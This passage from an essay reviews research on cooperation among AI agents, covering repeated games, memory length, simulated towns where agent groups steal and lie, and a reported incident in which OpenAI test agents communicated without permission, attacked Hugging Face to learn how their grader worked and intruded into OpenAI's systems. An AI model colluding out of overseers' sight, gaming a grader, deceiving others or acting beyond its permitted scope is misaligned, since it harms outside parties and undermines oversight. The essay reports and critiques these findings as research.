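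Cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8% to 57%. If capability were the main cause, cooperation should have changed in the same direction for both companies. Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation, but this is clearest for Anthropic's larger models, which all scored within three percentage points of one another. OpenAI's and Google's models each varied widely.

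Even a model's developer can be a poor predictor of whether the model will cooperate. In a contribution game described in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude cooperated 100% of the time and Grok 16%. Qwen never cooperated, although a Qwen model had cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma study.

A record of cooperation can also be misleading. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. If an AI ruler behaved like Gemini 3 Pro, its neighbours might see nothing wrong until it no longer expected to need their cooperation.

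### Long memories

AI rulers could have nearly perfect records of how others had treated them, but longer records can make AI agents cooperate less. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models in four games of up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Some memory should help, because a player that remembers nothing can't return a favour or punish a cheat, and cooperation was usually low when the agents could see no past rounds and much higher when they could see one or two. But longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% of the time when it could see 80.

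The old offences in the record, rather than its length, were mainly what reduced cooperation. In one test, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced most of it with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated, and cooperation largely recovered. When an agent with a long memory played one with a short memory, the agent with the long memory cooperated less.

Larger models did not always maintain cooperation better when they could see more past rounds. In a public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 75% with two rounds visible to 4% with 80, while Llama-3.3-70B's stayed at almost 100%. Reasoning before answering often reduced cooperation. In the game where this effect was largest for Llama, it always cooperated when it answered immediately but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning gave it more opportunity to list past betrayals.

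Reasoning about the future had the opposite effect. The researchers retrained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of long-term thinking from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in a game about trust that the examples had not covered. However, 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned not only to look ahead but also simply to cooperate.

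If the improvement came from looking ahead, this is evidence for the restraint argument, at least for rulers that expect to keep dealing with one another. But foresight would have to outweigh the effect of remembering past grievances, since two AI rulers that inherited a border dispute could reread a century of them before every negotiation.

### Ten agents to a town

These games leave out most of what a government does. In May 2026, the company Emergence AI published an experiment in which groups of ten AI agents governed themselves in simulated towns for 15 days. Agents could visit more than 40 places, including a town hall and a police station. They had to earn energy to stay alive, and could change the town's laws if 70% of voters agreed. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software let agents break them.

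Four of the towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The company's own report, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, and a technical paper of the same name by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) give these results:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 |
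| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost none, but they died because they did not do what they needed to survive. Gemini's agents committed hundreds and all survived. Peaceful rulers could therefore still ruin a society through incompetence, and a violent group of rulers could last.

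The Claude town was the most orderly. Its agents added 32 articles to their constitution and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Emergence AI suggests that the agents rubber-stamped proposals, which is a risk whenever the voters are copies of one model.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the town's accounts and found 18 cases there in which an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when it still had some. The Grok town had four such cases, but it lasted only about four days, so its daily rate was similar.

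In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents. The company's total is higher, at 352, so these counts may not be exact. A third Gemini agent committed only three crimes, so the choice of model did not by itself determine how an agent behaved. The three Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the town where every agent was Grok, possibly because calmer neighbours restrained them.

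Emergence AI warns of the opposite danger, that Claude agents that were peaceful on their own began to intimidate and steal when placed with agents running on other models. The paper's figures only weakly support this. They show three crimes by Claude agents out of 8,168 actions, all committed by the same agent.

The experiment is too small to rank the models. Emergence AI reports running each set-up "several times" with broadly similar outcomes, but it does not say how many, and the published figures come from one run of each. It also chose cheaper models to save money, so the results are weak evidence of how each company's best model would behave. The researchers did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model, which would have tested more directly whether capability helps.

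The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells AI agent systems to businesses. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes it as an enterprise AI startup. The company's report concludes that future AI systems will need formally verified safety designs, which have mathematical proofs that certain failures cannot happen. The experiment is better evidence that something could go wrong than that this remedy would work.

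### Cooperation at others' expense

A game's score usually measures only the players' gains and losses. Suppose seven AI rulers each put 20 tokens into the common fund from the public goods game. Together they gain 84 tokens, and a researcher would record perfect cooperation. The researcher would record the same result even if the fund grew by taking 200 tokens from people outside the game. Companies that fix prices likewise cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Affonso cites research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together without being programmed to.

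The one large real case of cooperation among AI agents, the attack on Hugging Face, also harmed an outsider. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had begun communicating without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

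Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they shared an interest in getting the automatic grader to pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They organised themselves well. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others divided their assignments further. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

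The agents cooperated far better than o3 did when sharing had no downside, and together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. But the attack harmed Hugging Face, and agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. AI rulers that worked well together could harm people in the same way, even if they had no particular wish to. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

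The attack also rested on a mistake. The agents believed the grader would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Hundreds of them worked towards a goal that made sense only if this belief was true, and they never corrected it despite all the messages they exchanged.

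The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the material. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report. Their findings cover about a week, but similar unauthorised communication had begun in training in May, and the agents continued to intrude into OpenAI's own systems after that week. The agents may therefore have cooperated more than the findings show.

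Nothing in the investigation suggests that the agents needed to cooperate better with one another. A refusal to join in would have protected Hugging Face, but an agent can score very well in a public goods game without learning to refuse.
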